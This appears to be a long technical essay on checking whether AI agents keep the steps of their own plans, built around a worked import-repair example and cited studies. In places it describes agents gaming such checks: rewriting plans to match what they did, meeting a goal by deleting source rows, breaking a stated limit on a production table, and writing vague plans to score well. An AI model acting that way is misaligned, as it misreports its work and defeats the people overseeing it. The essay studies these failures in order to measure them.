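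The hard part is telling nested conditions from parallel ones. The support-document rules do this by comparing the wording. They treat "if slot status is failed" and "if slot status is missing" as alternatives because the wording is so similar, and they treat a condition with different wording as nested. This could easily go wrong in a plan such as "If the schema changed, update the mapping file. If the schema change affects dates, fix the date parser too." The two conditions have similar wording, but the second is nested in the first. Treating it as an alternative would make the agent fix the date parser only when the schema hadn't changed.

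### "Until" and "for each"

"Until" can mark the end of a limit, as it does for the production table, or the end of a repeated action, as in "Rerun the import until the counts match." That instruction is one step, however many times the agent reruns the import, and the agent follows it by continuing until the counts match.

Some loops of this kind never finish, so a sensible agent eventually gives up. Kulkarni's system stops when an action has repeated more than twice, for instance when a user keeps supplying an invalid ID. If the import plan set no such limit and the agent stops after three reruns with the counts still different, the agent has broken the step as written. The verdict should include the number of attempts, to distinguish an agent that stopped after three reruns from one that never tried.

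RunAgent's FORALL covers "for each file" steps. Srivastava and colleagues added it because they observed that models told to do something for all items usually do it for only some of them. They give no figures, but their observation is a good reason for a checker to count the items.

A loop over ten files should count as one step, like the commitment to check every page of a list. Counting each file separately would let the loop dominate the score. Suppose a plan has a loop over ten files and four other steps, and the agent follows every step except the limit on the production table. If the loop counts as one step, the agent scores four out of five, or 80%. If it counts as ten, the agent scores 13 out of 14, or 93%, and more files would raise the score further.

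The verdict on a loop should include a count, because "broken, nine of ten files done" is much more informative than "broken". If the loop contains a condition, the count should cover only the files that met it. For example, suppose the step is "for each file, remove the header if there is one", and six of the ten files in a folder have headers. If the agent cleans five of those, the count should be five of six.

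The checker also has to decide which files count, because new files can arrive during the run and the agent may save its own output in the same folder. Unless the plan names the files, the natural choice is those in the folder when the agent started the loop. If the folder was empty then, the step is not triggered.

### Alternative plans

A plan may offer a choice, as in "I'll either restore the backup or rebuild the table". This is one step, and either action completes it. Listing the actions as separate steps would penalize every agent that did only one.

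A fallback looks similar, but the agent has to try the first option, and only its failure triggers the second. If the plan is "I'll restore the backup, and if that fails I'll rebuild the table", an agent that rebuilds the table straight away breaks the restore step, and its rebuild is outside the plan because no attempt to restore had failed. The word "or" alone doesn't settle which kind is meant. There is also a third kind, "Restore the backup, or rebuild the table if there isn't one", where the trigger is a missing backup rather than a failed attempt.

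### When the agent revises its plan

Some coding agents replace their whole stored plan at each update, so a checker needs to know whether a missing step was legitimately dropped. Singh's 1999 paper treats commitments as revocable in general, and considers the terms for revoking them no less important than the terms for satisfying them. A commitment can end early in two ways: the debtor can cancel it, subject to the group's policies, or the creditor or the group can release the debtor from it. If the agent writes "I won't compare the row counts after all", it cancels the step. If the user tells the agent to skip the comparison, the user releases it from the step, and the checker shouldn't count the omission against the agent.

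In the life cycle described above, cancelling a commitment before its trigger holds terminates it, while cancelling it afterwards violates it. The same distinction works well for conditional steps in a plan. An agent that drops the mapping update before it knows anything about the schema has only changed its plan, but if it has already found a renamed column, it has failed to do a step that was due.

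Unconditional steps are due from the start, so under the same rule an agent could never withdraw one without a breach. That is too strict, because plans should change as the agent learns more. A better rule is to mark a dropped step as withdrawn if the agent says it is dropping it before the end of the run and the trace supports its reason, and as broken otherwise. A withdrawal can't undo an earlier breach. For example, an agent that writes to the production table and then announces that it has dropped the limit on doing so has still broken that limit.

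The list should keep every step that appeared in any version of the plan, with the version that introduced it and what happened to it later. Suppose the agent reads the log, learns that the disk was full and the schema had not changed, and writes a new plan: "Clear some disk space, rerun the import and compare the row counts."

| Step | First plan | New plan | Entry in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
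| Update the mapping file | If the schema changed | Absent | Not triggered, so there is nothing to cancel |
| Rerun the import | If the schema changed | Unconditional | Replaced by a firm step |
| Clear disk space | Absent | Unconditional | Added in the new plan |
| Row counts match | Stated | "Compare" | Changed from a result to an action |
| Leave the production table alone | Stated | Absent | Still in force |

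The last two rows call for judgement. Comparing the row counts is a weaker commitment than making them match, so the list should show that the commitment was weakened. A new plan usually sets out what to do next, so leaving out the limit on the production table is poor evidence that the agent meant to lift it. It is safer to assume that a limit stays in force until the agent explicitly withdraws it or, if the user set it, until the user lifts it.

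An agent may also hand a step to another agent or to a colleague. Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, treats the original debtor, the agent that first committed to the step, as ultimately responsible after the transfer. On that view, an agent that delegates the rerun fulfills the step only if somebody reruns the import. The checker needs the other agent's trace to confirm that this happened.

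An agent that rewrites its plan after every action can make the plan match whatever it did, so it would score 100% if it were judged only against the plan in force at each moment. An agent that sensibly changed its plan would look unreliable if it were judged only against the first version. A report on the run should therefore give the score against the plan in force and the number of steps the agent withdrew after they were due.

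## Steps that state a goal, and steps left unsaid

A program can check "run the count query" by looking for one query in the trace. "Make sure the row counts match" is a result step, so no single call shows that the agent followed it, and the counts may match even if the agent does nothing.

### Goals to do and goals to be

Researchers who study software agents distinguish a "goal to do", which is a course of action, from a "goal to be", which is a state the agent wants to bring about. In 2002, de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues pointed out in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* that logical theories of agents used goals to be, while agent programming languages offered only goals to do.

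In the same year, Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, combined the two in one expression:

Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*)

The agent tries to reach the state *s* using the set of plans *P*, and gives up if *f* becomes true. In the import example, *s* is "the row counts match", *P* might contain "rerun the import" and "reload the missing rows", and *f* might be "the source is gone". The agent's sentence supplies only *s*.

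They illustrate the difference with a hungry cat that plans to jump onto a chair and from there to a table with food on it. Someone moves the chair, so the cat plans a new route to the table via a shelf. It finds food on the shelf and drops the rest of the plan. If the person had moved the food instead, the cat would have made every planned jump and reached an empty table. In both cases, checking the cat's actions gives the opposite result from checking whether it reached food.

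Hierarchical planning separately distinguishes tasks that an agent can carry out directly from tasks that it must first break down. "Run the count query" is a direct task for an agent with a query tool. "Repair the import" is a goal to do, but the agent has to break it down. Sardina and Padgham (2007), in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, combined these ideas in an agent language with separate types for goals that trigger ready-made procedures, goals that name a state and goals that call for planning.

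In a hierarchical planner, the designer usually writes down the permitted ways to break down each larger task. A checker has no such list for an agent's prose plan, so any breakdown it uses is partly a guess.

### Three ways to check a result step

A checker can treat "make sure the row counts match" in three ways:

- **Check the state.** The checker looks at whether the counts are equal when the step should be complete, whatever the agent did.
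- **Expand it into actions.** Someone lists in advance what the agent would have to do, such as query both counts and reload the missing rows if they differ. The checker then looks for those actions.
- **Mark it uncheckable.** The step stays on the list without a verdict.

The table compares the first two treatments on five runs. Unless the counts in a run matched from the start, they would have differed without the events described.

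| What happened | Check the state | Expand into actions | A careful reader's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The counts matched from the start, and the agent never compared them | Kept | Broken | The state holds, but the agent didn't make sure of it |
| The agent deleted old rows to free disk space, which happened to make the counts match, and it never compared them | Kept | Broken | The same |
| The agent deleted source rows until the counts matched | Kept | Broken | Kept to the letter, by means the user would probably reject |
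| The agent did every listed action, but the reload silently lost some rows | Broken | Kept | Broken |
| One call to a reconciliation tool compared the tables and loaded the missing rows | Kept | Broken | Kept |

Checking the state is too lenient in the first three runs. Expanding the step gives the wrong verdict in the last two, and it adds actions that aren't in the agent's plan.

Under Winikoff and colleagues' rules, a goal succeeds without any action if its state already holds. De Boer and colleagues go further and don't allow an agent to have a goal that it believes is already true. Both rules depend on what the agent believes. An agent that never compared the row counts has no basis for believing that they match, so under either rule it still has to check.

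The best way to check a "make sure" step is to check the state and also require a tool result that would have shown it to the agent. A step such as "the mapping file should cover the new column" needs only the check of the state. For both kinds of step, the list should record whether the agent brought the state about, something else did, or it was true from the start. If it was true from the start, the agent did not violate the step, but the step is no evidence that the agent followed its plan. The same applies to a step whose trigger never held.

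The end of the run can also be the wrong time to check a goal. In de Boer and colleagues' language, an agent can have the goals of being at home and being at the movies without having to be in both places at once. Similarly, an agent might plan to match the row counts in a staging table and then clear that table. The counts differ at the end of the run even though the agent did everything it planned. The checker should look at the state after the agent has had a chance to complete the step and before a later step changes that state.

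A trace shows a state only if something recorded it. If nobody queried the row counts, the checker can query them after the run, but by then the tables may have changed. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, a model used the action history and the current web page to judge whether each planned step had achieved its result. Its verdicts matched people's in 41 of 50 cases (82%). The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 90%.

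The same study shows why finding the planned action isn't enough. For GPT-5 nano, its main model, 34.2% of actions left the web page unchanged. In one example, the agent entered a postal code and assumed the search had worked without looking at the result.

A result step should be marked uncheckable only as a last resort, when neither the trace nor a later query can show the state, or when nobody can say what the state is, as with "make sure the code is clean". If result steps were marked uncheckable by default, an agent could avoid being checked at all by phrasing its whole plan as results.

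### Translating a stated goal into a formula

A formula can make a result step exact if the translation is right. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested the translation on its own in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*. They work for a company that uses planning programs to test video games, and wanted to let testers write goals in ordinary English.

The company's employees wrote the test's 90 goals. More than half came from people who had never used PDDL and had not seen the formal models of the games. The goals covered eight domains, four of them standard planning puzzles and four inspired by video games. Half of the goals, such as "Restore the player's health to maximum," could be expressed in PDDL. The rest asked for things PDDL could not express with the models provided. For example, "hide under a staircase" could not be expressed because the model of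 that game contained no staircases.

Each prompt contained the formal model of the domain, a list of the available objects and the tester's goal. The language model had to return either a PDDL goal or a short explanation of why the goal couldn't be expressed. The researchers automatically accepted translations that exactly matched a reference answer, and a PDDL expert reviewed the rest.

| Model | Correct | Wrote a formula for an inexpressible goal | Refused an expressible goal |
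|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 93% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 3 | 3 |

The best and worst models were only three goals apart, so the ranking means little. Most errors came from misjudging whether a goal could be expressed at all. Apart from those errors, each model mistranslated at most two goals.

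These results are far better than those in the PDDL benchmark described earlier, where 24.8–34.2% of translations were correct. The narrow task probably explains much of the difference. An expert had already decided which facts about the game mattered and named each one, so the model only had to choose among those names. The prompt also let the model decline goals that could not be expressed. The models often wrote formulas for such goals until Balyo and colleagues added examples of why a goal might be inexpressible.

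Parts of the test were also easy. All four goals in the parking puzzle describe the same arrangement of cars, and two of them have identical wording. For the inexpressible goals, any refusal counted as correct, even if the model gave a bad reason. One expressible goal was "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible", but a PDDL goal can't include "as fast as possible", so even a correct translation leaves that out.

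The same approach could work for agents that do similar jobs repeatedly. An expert could define a term for the number of rows in a table, and a model could then translate the result step as

(= (rows source) (rows target))

If the plan doesn't make clear which tables the agent means, the model should decline, as it should have done for the test's deliberately ambiguous "build an army of 5 tanks". Writing a domain model takes expert effort, but one domain model can serve hundreds of game tests. A nightly import might justify the same effort, but it would be hard to justify for a plan that runs only once.

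### Limits

Some of the goals that PDDL could not express resemble limits, such as "Verify you can't build research level 8 before building research level 6." This has a similar form to the import plan's limit, "leave the production table alone until the tests pass", but it concerns what the game prevents rather than what the agent refrains from doing. The classical form of PDDL used in the test can describe a state to reach, but it can't rule out anything on the way there. Later versions can place constraints on the whole run.

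A checker that treats a limit as an ordinary result step also gets it wrong. The production table is unchanged when the run begins, so under Winikoff and colleagues' rule, a goal of "the production table is unchanged" succeeds immediately and the agent drops it. An agent that wrote to the table a minute later would have reached its goal first. A limit has to hold throughout a stretch of the run, so its record needs more detail than a result step does:

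- **Start.** The limit applies from the moment the agent writes it, unless the plan gives another starting point.
- **End.** The limit on the production table ends with the first passing test result. The plan doesn't name the tests, so the checker has to note which ones it accepted.
- **Breach.** Any write to the table counts, whether it comes from a direct query, the import job, a script or another agent working on the first agent's behalf.
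- **Evidence.** The record names every log in which a breach would appear.

The plan may also leave unclear when a limit ends. Suppose the tests pass, the agent edits the mapping file again, and then it writes to the production table. "Until the tests pass" literally permits this write, but the tests passed on an earlier version of the mapping file. The checker should count the limit as kept and flag the write for a person to review.

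A single logged call can show that the agent updated the mapping file, even if the log has gaps elsewhere. But when the plan sets a limit, such as not writing to the production table, a gap anywhere in the part of the log that the limit covers could hide a breach. Suppose the agent runs 20 scripts whose contents the log doesn't record, and each has an independent 1% chance of writing to the table. The chance that at least one did so is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

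Other evidence can fill the gap. If the database keeps its own record of writes, that record is better evidence than the agent's log. If the agent had no permission to write to the table and nobody else could write for it, the checker doesn't need to search for writes. Comparing copies of the table from before and after the stretch is weaker evidence, because an agent could write to the table and then undo the change. Without one of the stronger sources, the checker should report only "no breach found" and list the logs it searched.

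### The case for and against unsaid steps

Dalvi Mishra, Tandon and colleagues (2019) note in *Everything Happens for a Reason* that descriptions of processes usually don't state what each action requires or what it changes. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Action Conditions from Instructional Manuals for Instruction Understanding*, give the example of instructions to heat a pan, where the writer rarely adds that the pan is now hot.

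In the import plan, the limit on the production table applies until a test run, but the plan doesn't state the test run as a step. If the list of steps leaves it out too, an agent can repair the import and stop without seeing a test result. The production data will still be out of date, and the score won't reflect the problem.

But the agent never said it would run the tests itself. It is also unclear where to stop adding steps, because the plan depends just as much on a working database connection and permission to edit the mapping file.

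An analyst who has seen the trace can also add unstated steps that match it. Suppose five stated steps applied and the agent followed four, for a score of 80%. The analyst sees that the agent also ran the tests, backed up the mapping file and checked the disk, and adds all three as steps the plan obviously required. The score rises to seven out of eight, or 88%. Another analyst, who starts from a report of what went wrong, instead adds three precautions the agent didn't take, and the score falls to four out of eight, or 50%.

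Jia and colleagues guard against this in their instructions for the judge that grades the quality of an agent's plan. They tell the judge "Do NOT infer or fill gaps using execution steps" and forbid it to use the agent's later choices to find weaknesses in the initial plan. They did not test how well the judge follows these instructions, which is another reason to finish the list before opening the trace.

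A rule can help find unsaid steps without using the trace. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues assumed that if a step changes something, the next step that mentions the same thing depends on that change. Human reviewers had to correct about 15% of the resulting links in the test set. The same idea can be applied backwards to a plan, by looking for a step that brings about each state the plan waits for or depends on. The import plan includes "until the tests pass" but has no step that produces a test result, so a step has been left unsaid.

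People may still disagree about which actions depend on which conditions. Wu and colleagues had workers mark the actions and conditions in online how-to guides, then link each condition to its action. On WikiHow articles, agreement was 0.90 for the marked text but only 0.57 for the links. The first figure is probably too high, because the workers could choose from pieces of text that a program had already highlighted. But the low agreement on links suggests that lists of unsaid steps will vary more than lists of stated ones.

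### Stated, presupposed and sensible steps

A step can be labeled stated, presupposed, or merely sensible. It is stated if the agent's words commit the agent to it. It is presupposed if a stated step depends on it or would be pointless without it. It is merely sensible if a careful agent would probably do it but the stated steps make sense without it.

| Step | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Update the mapping file, if the schema changed | Stated | The agent wrote it |
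| Compare the row counts | Stated | It is part of what "make sure" means |
| Find out whether the schema changed | Presupposed | The agent has to know this to choose between the two branches |
| Run the tests | Presupposed, by an unnamed actor | The limit on the production table waits for their result |
| Back up the mapping file before editing it | Sensible | The agent can make the edit without a backup |
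| Tell the user why the import failed | Sensible | The agent planned to find the cause, but not to report it |

The boundary isn't always sharp. For example, "Compare the row counts" spells out what an existing step requires, so it belongs in that step's record rather than on a separate line.

Only stated steps should count towards the score. A report on the run can list the presupposed steps separately, showing whether each one happened and who did it. In the run where nobody ran the tests, the agent would score five out of five, and the report would show why the production data was still out of date. If the agent had instead written to the production table without waiting, it would already have broken the limit, so scoring the test run as well would penalise it twice for the same mistake.

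Sensible steps that a plan leaves out matter when assessing how good the plan was. An agent that forgets to plan a backup may have planned badly, but it doesn't depart from its plan by not making one.

### How much detail different planners leave out

Whether a step counts as unsaid also depends on how much detail the writer included. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* compared models' plans with reference plans for 104 tasks on live websites. The researchers count the reference plans as human-written, but GPT-5 nano drafted them from experts' notes on the essential points of each task, and the researchers then corrected the drafts by hand.

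A model compared each pair of plans and gave every reference step one of four labels:

- Matched: exactly one step in the model's plan corresponds to it.
- Partial: the model's plan covers only some of it.
- Split: several steps in the model's plan correspond to it.
- Missing: nothing in the model's plan corresponds to it.

It also marked a step in the model's plan as unmatched if it had no counterpart in the reference plan. The table gives the results for plans in ordinary language from three models, and for GPT-5 nano's plans in a PDDL-like form. The reference plans averaged 3.04 steps.

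| | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 nano, PDDL-like | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps | 5.51 | 4.39 | 4.89 | 3.63 |
| Reference steps matched | 60.6% | 67.7% | 54.9% | 61.4% |
| Reference steps partial | 5.7% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 8.5% |
| Reference steps split | 29.5% | 22.7% | 30.8% | 18.5% |
| Reference steps missing | 4.2% | 2.2% | 7.5% | 11.6% |
| Model's steps unmatched | 29.4% | 15.4% | 17.4% | 21.6% |

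GPT-5 nano's ordinary-language plans covered nearly 96% of the reference steps at least in part, but only about 61% of the reference steps had a one-to-one match. Most of the difference arose because a single step in one plan was split into several in the other. Counting only one-to-one matches would make two plans look much less alike than they are.

Among the ordinary-language plans, those with fewer steps left out more of the reference steps. GPT-5 nano's PDDL-like plans, however, had both fewer steps and fewer omissions than its ordinary-language plans. The instructions may also have affected the level of detail. They called for both "atomic" steps and high-level skills that the agent could break down later, and a model could reasonably prioritize either.

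One reference step reads "Add the highest rated activity to your wish list." A model's plan was to open the activity's page and then click the button to save it. If the website also lets users save an activity from the list of results, an agent that does so follows the reference step but skips the model's step of opening the page. A detail that one plan leaves out can be a separate commitment in another, so a checker shouldn't fill gaps in an agent's plan with steps from a more detailed plan for the same task.

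Unmatched steps are not necessarily mistakes either. For a request to find the deals at an amusement park, the reference plan has the agent go to the park's page and then to its ticket store. GPT-5 nano's plan also includes a fallback if there is no deals section, and a final report listing the deals. The reference plan omits telling the user what the agent found, though that is presumably the purpose of the request.

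The percentages depend on the model that assigned the labels, and the study reports no human check of them. The researchers used GPT-5 nano for evaluation throughout, so it probably judged its own plans against references it had helped to write. That could have made its plans look closer to the references than the other models' plans did.

Plans that were less like the reference plans could still work better. When GPT-5 nano failed at a task, it could write a new plan using what it had learned. After replanning, the share of matched steps fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for ordinary-language plans and from 67.7% to 59.0% for PDDL-like ones, yet the agent completed more of its planned steps and more of its tasks. Missing steps in the PDDL-like plans rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Part of that rise may come from the instruction to list only the remaining steps if the model kept its earlier plan. Steps the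 agent had already completed would then be absent from the new plan and could count as missing.

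## How to tell whether a list of steps is right

Comparing a plan with a reference plan only makes sense if the reference is right. Testing how a plan was split into steps raises the same problem, because someone has to supply the reference list of steps.

### Whether one correct list exists

Most plans probably have no single correct list of steps. Fournier and Inkpen (2012), in *Segmentation Similarity and Agreement*, thought it improbable that anyone could find one correct division of a text from people's answers, because people work at slightly different levels of detail. They recommended comparing a program's division with those of several people instead of treating one person's answer as the truth.

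Detailed instructions don't remove the disagreement. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) wrote guidelines for extracting facts from German administrative documents, with rules for references, conditions and conjunctions. Two people independently annotated three documents, and seven language models annotated 800. After several revisions of the guidelines, agreement still varied widely between people, between models, and between people and models. Annotators differed most in how finely they split sentences with an "and" or a condition, and in whether they repeated the condition in each fact. Three documents are very few and the models are old, but the same difficulty arises in this sentence from the import plan, which has both a condition and an "and": "If the source schema changed, I'll update the mapping file and rerun the import".

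Some lists are still plainly wrong, such as one that omits the limit on the production table. A useful test has to distinguish such errors from harmless differences in step size.

### What the agreement figures measure

The agreement figures reported so far range from 0.35 to 0.99. The highest is for Liu and colleagues' four fixed phases, and the lowest is for whether a run kept to a free-form plan in Oota and colleagues' test. Tang and colleagues' annotators reached 0.94 when they labelled the outcomes of chatbot replies under a written protocol.

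These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because none of the people in these studies divided a plan into steps. Depending on the study, they named the phase of a single action they were given, judged a whole run or labelled a whole reply.

An agreement score may not measure whether annotators divided a text in the same places, even when they marked the passages themselves. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), three language models each marked and labelled passages in ten agent traces using the same codebook. On the 523 passages that matched across all three, Fleiss' κ was 0.76 for broad types of action. All three chose the same type and subtype for only 330 of these passages (63%). The 523 exclude passages that the models divided differently, so both figures measure only agreement on labels.

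### Comparing where two people cut

Measures for the cuts themselves need small units between which a cut can fall. The import plan has nine clauses:

1. I'll check the import log
2. to find out why last night's run failed.
3. If the source schema changed,
4. I'll update the mapping file
5. and rerun the import;
6. otherwise I may need to contact the vendor.
7. Then make sure the row counts match,
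8. and leave the production table alone
9. until the tests pass.

Suppose one annotator divides a nine-clause plan into six steps: clauses 1–2, 3–4, 5, 6, 7 and 8–9. The annotator has cut the plan at five of the eight boundaries between clauses.

WindowDiff slides a window of *k* clauses along the text and counts the windows in which two annotators made different numbers of cuts:

WD = (1 / (*N* − *k*)) · Σᵢ 𝟙[*b*(*R*ᵢ) ≠ *b*(*H*ᵢ)]

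Here *N* is the number of clauses plus one, and *b*(*R*ᵢ) and *b*(*H*ᵢ) are the numbers of cuts that the two annotators made inside window *i*. A score of 0 means that both annotators made the same number of cuts in every window. The window is normally half the average length of a reference segment, which is three quarters of a clause in the import plan. A window must span at least two clauses to contain a cut, so the normal setting doesn't work for a plan this short.

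Fournier and Inkpen's segmentation similarity counts the edits needed to turn one set of cuts into the other, without using a window. It subtracts that count from the number of possible cuts, then divides the result by the number of possible cuts. Adding or removing a cut is one edit. So is moving a cut to the neighbouring place, because people often agree that a cut exists but not exactly where it falls.

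Both measures assume that every clause belongs to some step. Annotators of a plan also decide which passages contain no commitment, and Krippendorff's α for unitising covers that decision as well. Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, defines it as

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement. Each pair of overlapping steps adds the length that only one of the two covers, and each step with no counterpart adds twice its own length. *D*ₒ is this total divided by the number of overlapping pairs and unmatched steps. *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, averaged over all pairs of steps and all the ways of sliding one past the other. If the steps have no labels, *D*ₑ simplifies to the sum of their squared lengths divided by the sum of their lengths.

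Suppose a second annotator marks the same steps but leaves out the limit, clauses 8–9. The five steps that match exactly add nothing, and the limit, which is two clauses long, adds four, so *D*ₒ is 4/6, or 0.67. The lengths of both annotators' steps sum to 16, and the squared lengths sum to 26, so *D*ₑ is 1.63 and α is 0.59.

The table compares the first annotator's list with three others, each with one change.

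| Change in the second list | WindowDiff, two clauses | WindowDiff, three clauses | Segmentation similarity | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update and rerun form one step | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| The "if" clause stands alone, and update and rerun form one step | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| The limit is missing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.59 |

The first change is harmless, since the merged step keeps its condition. The second separates the condition from both actions, yet segmentation similarity and WindowDiff with the wider window each give the two changes the same score. Leniency about a cut that is one clause off makes sense when dividing an article into topics, but in a plan that clause may be the condition that triggers an action. Both boundary measures give the third list a perfect score, although it lacks the plan's most important limit.

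α happens to put the three in a sensible order, but it does so by length. Leaving out "check the import log to find out why last night's run failed", which is also two clauses long, would give 0.59 too.

James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus* that segmentation measures have no standard scale for judging whether a score is good and depend heavily on the task, so comparisons within one task are more informative. In *Developing a Guideline for the Labovian-Structural Analysis of Oral Narratives in Japanese* (2026), three annotators divided Japanese interviews into clauses and reached 0.80 on boundary similarity, a later measure based on the same kinds of edits. Clauses have grammatical definitions, so 0.80 may be hard to match for commitments.

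One plan also has too few steps for a reliable estimate. *Krippendorff's Alpha-reliabilities for Unitizing a Continuum* (Mathet, 2016) documents a free program that estimates a confidence interval by resampling. In the program's built-in example, a coefficient closely related to the α above is 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.53.

The program doesn't accept overlapping units from one annotator, which is a problem for plans because two steps can share one "if" clause. Measures of this kind therefore suit splitting by rules, where every step is a piece of the text, but not a list that a model has rewritten.

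### Comparing steps with a reference list

Rewritten steps have to be compared by content. *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (2026) compares plans with a reference ("gold") plan using precision (the share of listed steps that are in the reference) and recall (the share of reference steps that are listed). Two annotators produced its human labels independently, and a senior third annotator settled their disagreements.

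The reference here is the six stated steps of the import plan. A model returns five steps: check the log; update the mapping file and rerun the import if the schema changed; contact the vendor if it didn't; match the row counts; and run the tests. If each step can match only one other, four match, so precision is 4/5 (80%) and recall is 4/6 (67%). If the merged step can match both the update and the rerun, recall rises to 5/6 (83%). The scores then reflect only the two errors that matter, the missing limit and the test run that the agent never promised.

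A program can do the matching. Schmidt and colleagues turned each fact into a vector that represents its meaning, used the Hungarian algorithm to find the best one-to-one pairing, and discarded pairs that were not similar enough. Relying on similarity is risky for limits, though, because "the agent writes to the production table" and "the agent does not write to the production table" share nearly all their words. A person should confirm the pairs that involve a limit or a condition.

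### Scoring a list without a reference

Writing reference lists takes time, so it would help to score a list against the original text alone. *DecMetrics* (Huang, September 2025) proposes three such measures for factual claims. They rely on entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is.

- Completeness is the probability that the split claims, taken together, cover the original: cp(*c*, *ac*) = P(*y* = supported | *c*, *ac*), where *c* is the original text, *ac* is the merged list of claims and *y* is the verdict of an entailment model.
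- Correctness is the share of the split claims that the original entails.
- Semantic entropy measures variety. The entailment model groups claims that overlap in meaning, and the score is −Σ P(*C*) log P(*C*), where P(*C*) is the share of claims in group *C*.

Huang trained an entailment model for these measures on claims that a language model had split from 180 Wikipedia summaries. The model was right on 99.1% of held-out pairs made in the same way, compared with 94.3% for the best existing model. On two standard entailment datasets it scored 83.3% and 72.0%, while the best existing models reached about 95% and 94%. It probably fits the kind of data it was trained on too closely to be trusted on plans without new training.

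The table shows scores for three general models and for DecModel, a much smaller model that Huang trained with the measures as its reward.

| Model | Completeness | Correctness | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.32 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | 80.1% | 80.1% | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.4% | 10.8% | 2.62 |
| DecModel, large version | 93.7% | 99.0% | 0.28 |

Llama has by far the highest entropy and by far the lowest correctness, because invented claims add variety. Invented steps would also raise the entropy of a plan. Six distinct steps have an entropy of 1.79, using natural logarithms. Adding an invented step raises it to 1.95, while adding a repeat of one of the six lowers it only to 1.75.

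The high percentages are also less impressive because the test claims split into only 1.53 parts on average, and Huang notes that a model that returns a claim unchanged scores well on completeness and correctness. Despite the good scores, all seven fact-checking systems that Huang tested were less accurate with DecModel's claims than with unsplit text, and the best fell from 74.7% to 72.4%. Huang attributes the drop to the rule that every part of a claim must pass.

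Entailment leaves three gaps when the text is a plan:

- **Order.** The import plan entails "the agent updates the mapping file if the schema changed" and the matching sentence about the rerun, so both pass the correctness test even if the list has lost their order. Completeness should catch the loss, but Huang made its training examples by shuffling the parts of a claim and labelling the shuffled set complete. That teaches the model to ignore order.
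- **Triggers.** Dropping a condition makes a step stronger than the plan, which a good entailment model should reject. Adding a condition makes it weaker, and a weaker statement follows from a stronger one. "I'll check the log" entails "if the run failed, the agent checks the log", so the invented condition passes the correctness test.
- **Strength.** For the same reason, "the agent may contact the vendor" passes as a correct version of "I'll contact the vendor", although it no longer binds the agent.

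Completeness could in principle expose all three, but it is a single probability for the whole list, and losing one word may barely change it. It is safer to compare each step's trigger, order and strength fields separately and report how often each field is right.

### The checkable share

A perfect list can still contain commitments that no trace could confirm, such as "I'll be careful with production". The checkable share shows how much of the plan remains:

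checkable share = commitments that the trace could settle / all commitments in the plan

A conditional step counts as checkable if the trace can show whether its condition was met, even if it never was. Counting commitments is better than counting words, because a word count would penalise an agent for explaining its reasons.

Suppose two agents repair the import in the same way, and both write to the production table too early. One agent's plan had five commitments that applied, all checkable, and the agent kept four, so it scores 80%. The other agent wrote, "I'll check the import log, sort out the problem and be careful with production." Only the first of these commitments is checkable, and the agent kept it, so it scores 100% with a checkable share of one third. If the agent could have either kept or broken each of the two vague commitments, the true share it kept could be as low as 33%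 or as high as 100%.

A score for how well an agent followed its plan should always appear with the share of the plan's steps that could be checked. Oota and colleagues' verifier sets aside steps that match no executable action, so a pass covers only the remaining steps. In the extreme case, DeepEval gives a perfect score to a trace with no plan.

If developers train agents on such a score, or use it to choose between agents, they will favour vague plans, because vague plans are harder to break and so score better. This can happen without any agent intending it. The argument rests on how the score works, not on evidence that agents already write this way.

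Success at a task may depend only weakly on the quality of the written plan. On household tasks, Oota and colleagues had a judge model grade the plans, with marks off for unclear steps. The grades correlated only weakly with the agent's success, at no more than 0.18. In the same tasks, agents that could revise the rest of their plan after each step completed 100% of their planned steps but succeeded at only 55–66% of the tasks.

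A developer could test the argument by telling an agent in half of its runs that someone will score it on following its plan, then comparing the checkable share of its plans between the two halves. The developer would also need to track the number of commitments, because an agent can raise its share by promising trivial things, such as opening a file it has to open anyway.

### A validation that a team could run

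The measures above show how far two lists differ. A team that wants to use the lists also needs to know whether the differences change its conclusions, which it could find out as follows:

1. Draw a sample of plans that includes conditions, hedges, results and limits.
2. Have two annotators divide every plan into steps under the same written rules, without seeing the traces or each other's work.
3. Pair the steps and classify each difference by the type of step it affects.
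4. Check every run against both lists, with the same judge and the same rules for evidence.
5. Where the verdicts differ, apply the differences one at a time to find the one responsible.

Using the same judge throughout matters because a different judge could change the verdict by doing the matching differently. If the judge is a model, the team should run it twice on the same list to see how many verdicts change even though the list hasn't.

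This invented example has 100 runs, 50 from each of two agents. A run passes if the agent kept every commitment that came due. Sixty runs pass under the first annotator's lists and 54 under the second's. The verdicts agree on 86 runs (κ = 0.72). The table shows where the lists differ and what causes the 14 disagreements.

| What the annotators disagreed about | Differences | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
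| Whether to split an action | 40 | 1 |
| Whether a hedged step is firm | 12 | 3 |
| Which steps a trigger covers | 9 | 4 |
| What state a result step names | 8 | 1 |
| Whether a limit is present, or when it ends | 5 | 5 |

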